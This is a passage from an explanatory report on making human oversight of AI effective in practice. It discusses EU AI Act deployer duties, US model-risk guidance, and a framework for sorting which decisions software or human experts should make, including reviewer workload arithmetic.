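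It is much easier to name a person to oversee an AI system than to make their oversight effective. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that firms tend to treat an organisation chart as proof of oversight. The chart would not show whether the person has time to read anything. The legal duty to stay aware of the tendency to over-trust AI may not achieve much, since few of Anthropic's paid testers refused an obviously dangerous command.

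*Beyond Procedural Compliance* argues that laws assume people already have the ability to oversee AI and offer no way to develop it. The 2026 regulation strengthens that criticism slightly, because organisations that once had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough now only have to take measures to support their learning. Article 26 will still require proper training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

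US banking regulators describe the expert's role more fully, though their guidance is only advice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge" of the statistical models that banks use. The people who challenge a model need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. A bank may use an unvalidated model if the business need is urgent, but it should then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Banks should also name who is responsible for each main task. For models of little importance, listing them and monitoring their performance may be enough.

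The guidance also suggests checking the experts. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, banks can compare its results with what happened. The example firm could do this with its reviewers by recording how likely they thought a fault was and comparing those estimates with how often faults appeared.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), another regulator's notice of the same guidance, stresses that the guidance is not enforceable and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, though the regulators plan to ask banks for information about both. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to work out the risks of AI agents by themselves. The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules from its definition of a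 model. If the example firm were a large US bank, the guidance would cover neither its refund agent nor the £200 limit that controls it.

### Sorting decisions

Before the example firm gives a decision to software, it could ask four things about it:

- **Precision.** Would two experts who applied the written rule separately to 20 past cases get the same answers?
- **Novelty.** Does the decision involve a tool, a use or a group of people that the rule's author did not have in mind?
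- **Severity.** How bad is the worst plausible result, counting every case the decision affects?
- **Reversibility.** Could the firm undo the result, and would it find out in time?

Koch's rubric helps a firm decide whether software can enforce a duty as a system runs, while these questions help it decide who should make the decision. The precision test is quick and fairly demanding. If the experts would disagree on 10% of cases, they would agree on all 20 test cases only 12% of the time.

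When the rule is imprecise or the situation is new, an expert should decide. When the rule is precise and the situation is familiar, software can decide, as long as the harm would be small or the firm could undo it. If the harm would be both severe and permanent, software can refuse an action by itself, but only a person should be able to approve it.

| Decision | Precise rule? | New? | Worst plausible result | Can the firm undo it? | Who decides |
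|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an £80 refund | Yes | No | £80 lost, or more if many are wrong | Rarely | Software, within a daily limit |
| Move the contract-drafting system to its vendor's new model | Partly | Partly | A bad clause in dozens of signed contracts | The model yes, the contracts no | An expert, after automatic tests |
| Let an AI system choose which customers may pay in instalments | No | Yes | Thousands of people unfairly refused | Only if the firm finds out | A senior manager, on experts' advice |
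| Stop the refund agent when payments surge | Yes | No | Some customers wait a few hours | Yes | Software stops it, a person restarts it |

The contract system is the hardest case to decide. Software can check that the new model's drafts still include every required clause, and if the vendor changed its model every week, the firm would want to rely on such checks alone. But a lawyer should read some of the drafts, because a clause can be present and still be badly worded.

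The instalment decision needs the most judgement, because people disagree about what fairness requires. If the firm offers credit to individuals in the EU, it will probably also have to assign trained people to oversee the system once the postponed rules apply.

Stopping the refund agent needs much less judgement than restarting it. An unnecessary stop causes a few hours' delay, so the firm can let a simple rule trigger it. Before restarting the agent, somebody has to understand why payments surged. The same arrangement would be wrong for a system whose sudden shutdown could hurt people, such as one that directs ambulances.

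Someone outside the product team should also answer the four questions, for the reason Krieger gave about Meta. Any reviewer should be able to call in a case for review.

Sorting also has to leave the experts enough time. With 120 systems, teams submit 240 changes a month. If a tenth of these go to an expert for five hours each, the reviews take 120 of the three reviewers' 300 hours. Checking twelve randomly chosen routine cases takes another 60 hours, and the firm might set aside 60 more for writing rules and considering exceptions. The reviewers would then be busy 80% of the time, which leaves some time for an urgent case or an odd result that someone wants to look into. If the test sent them 15% of changes instead of 10%, they would have no spare time, and the queue would start to grow again.
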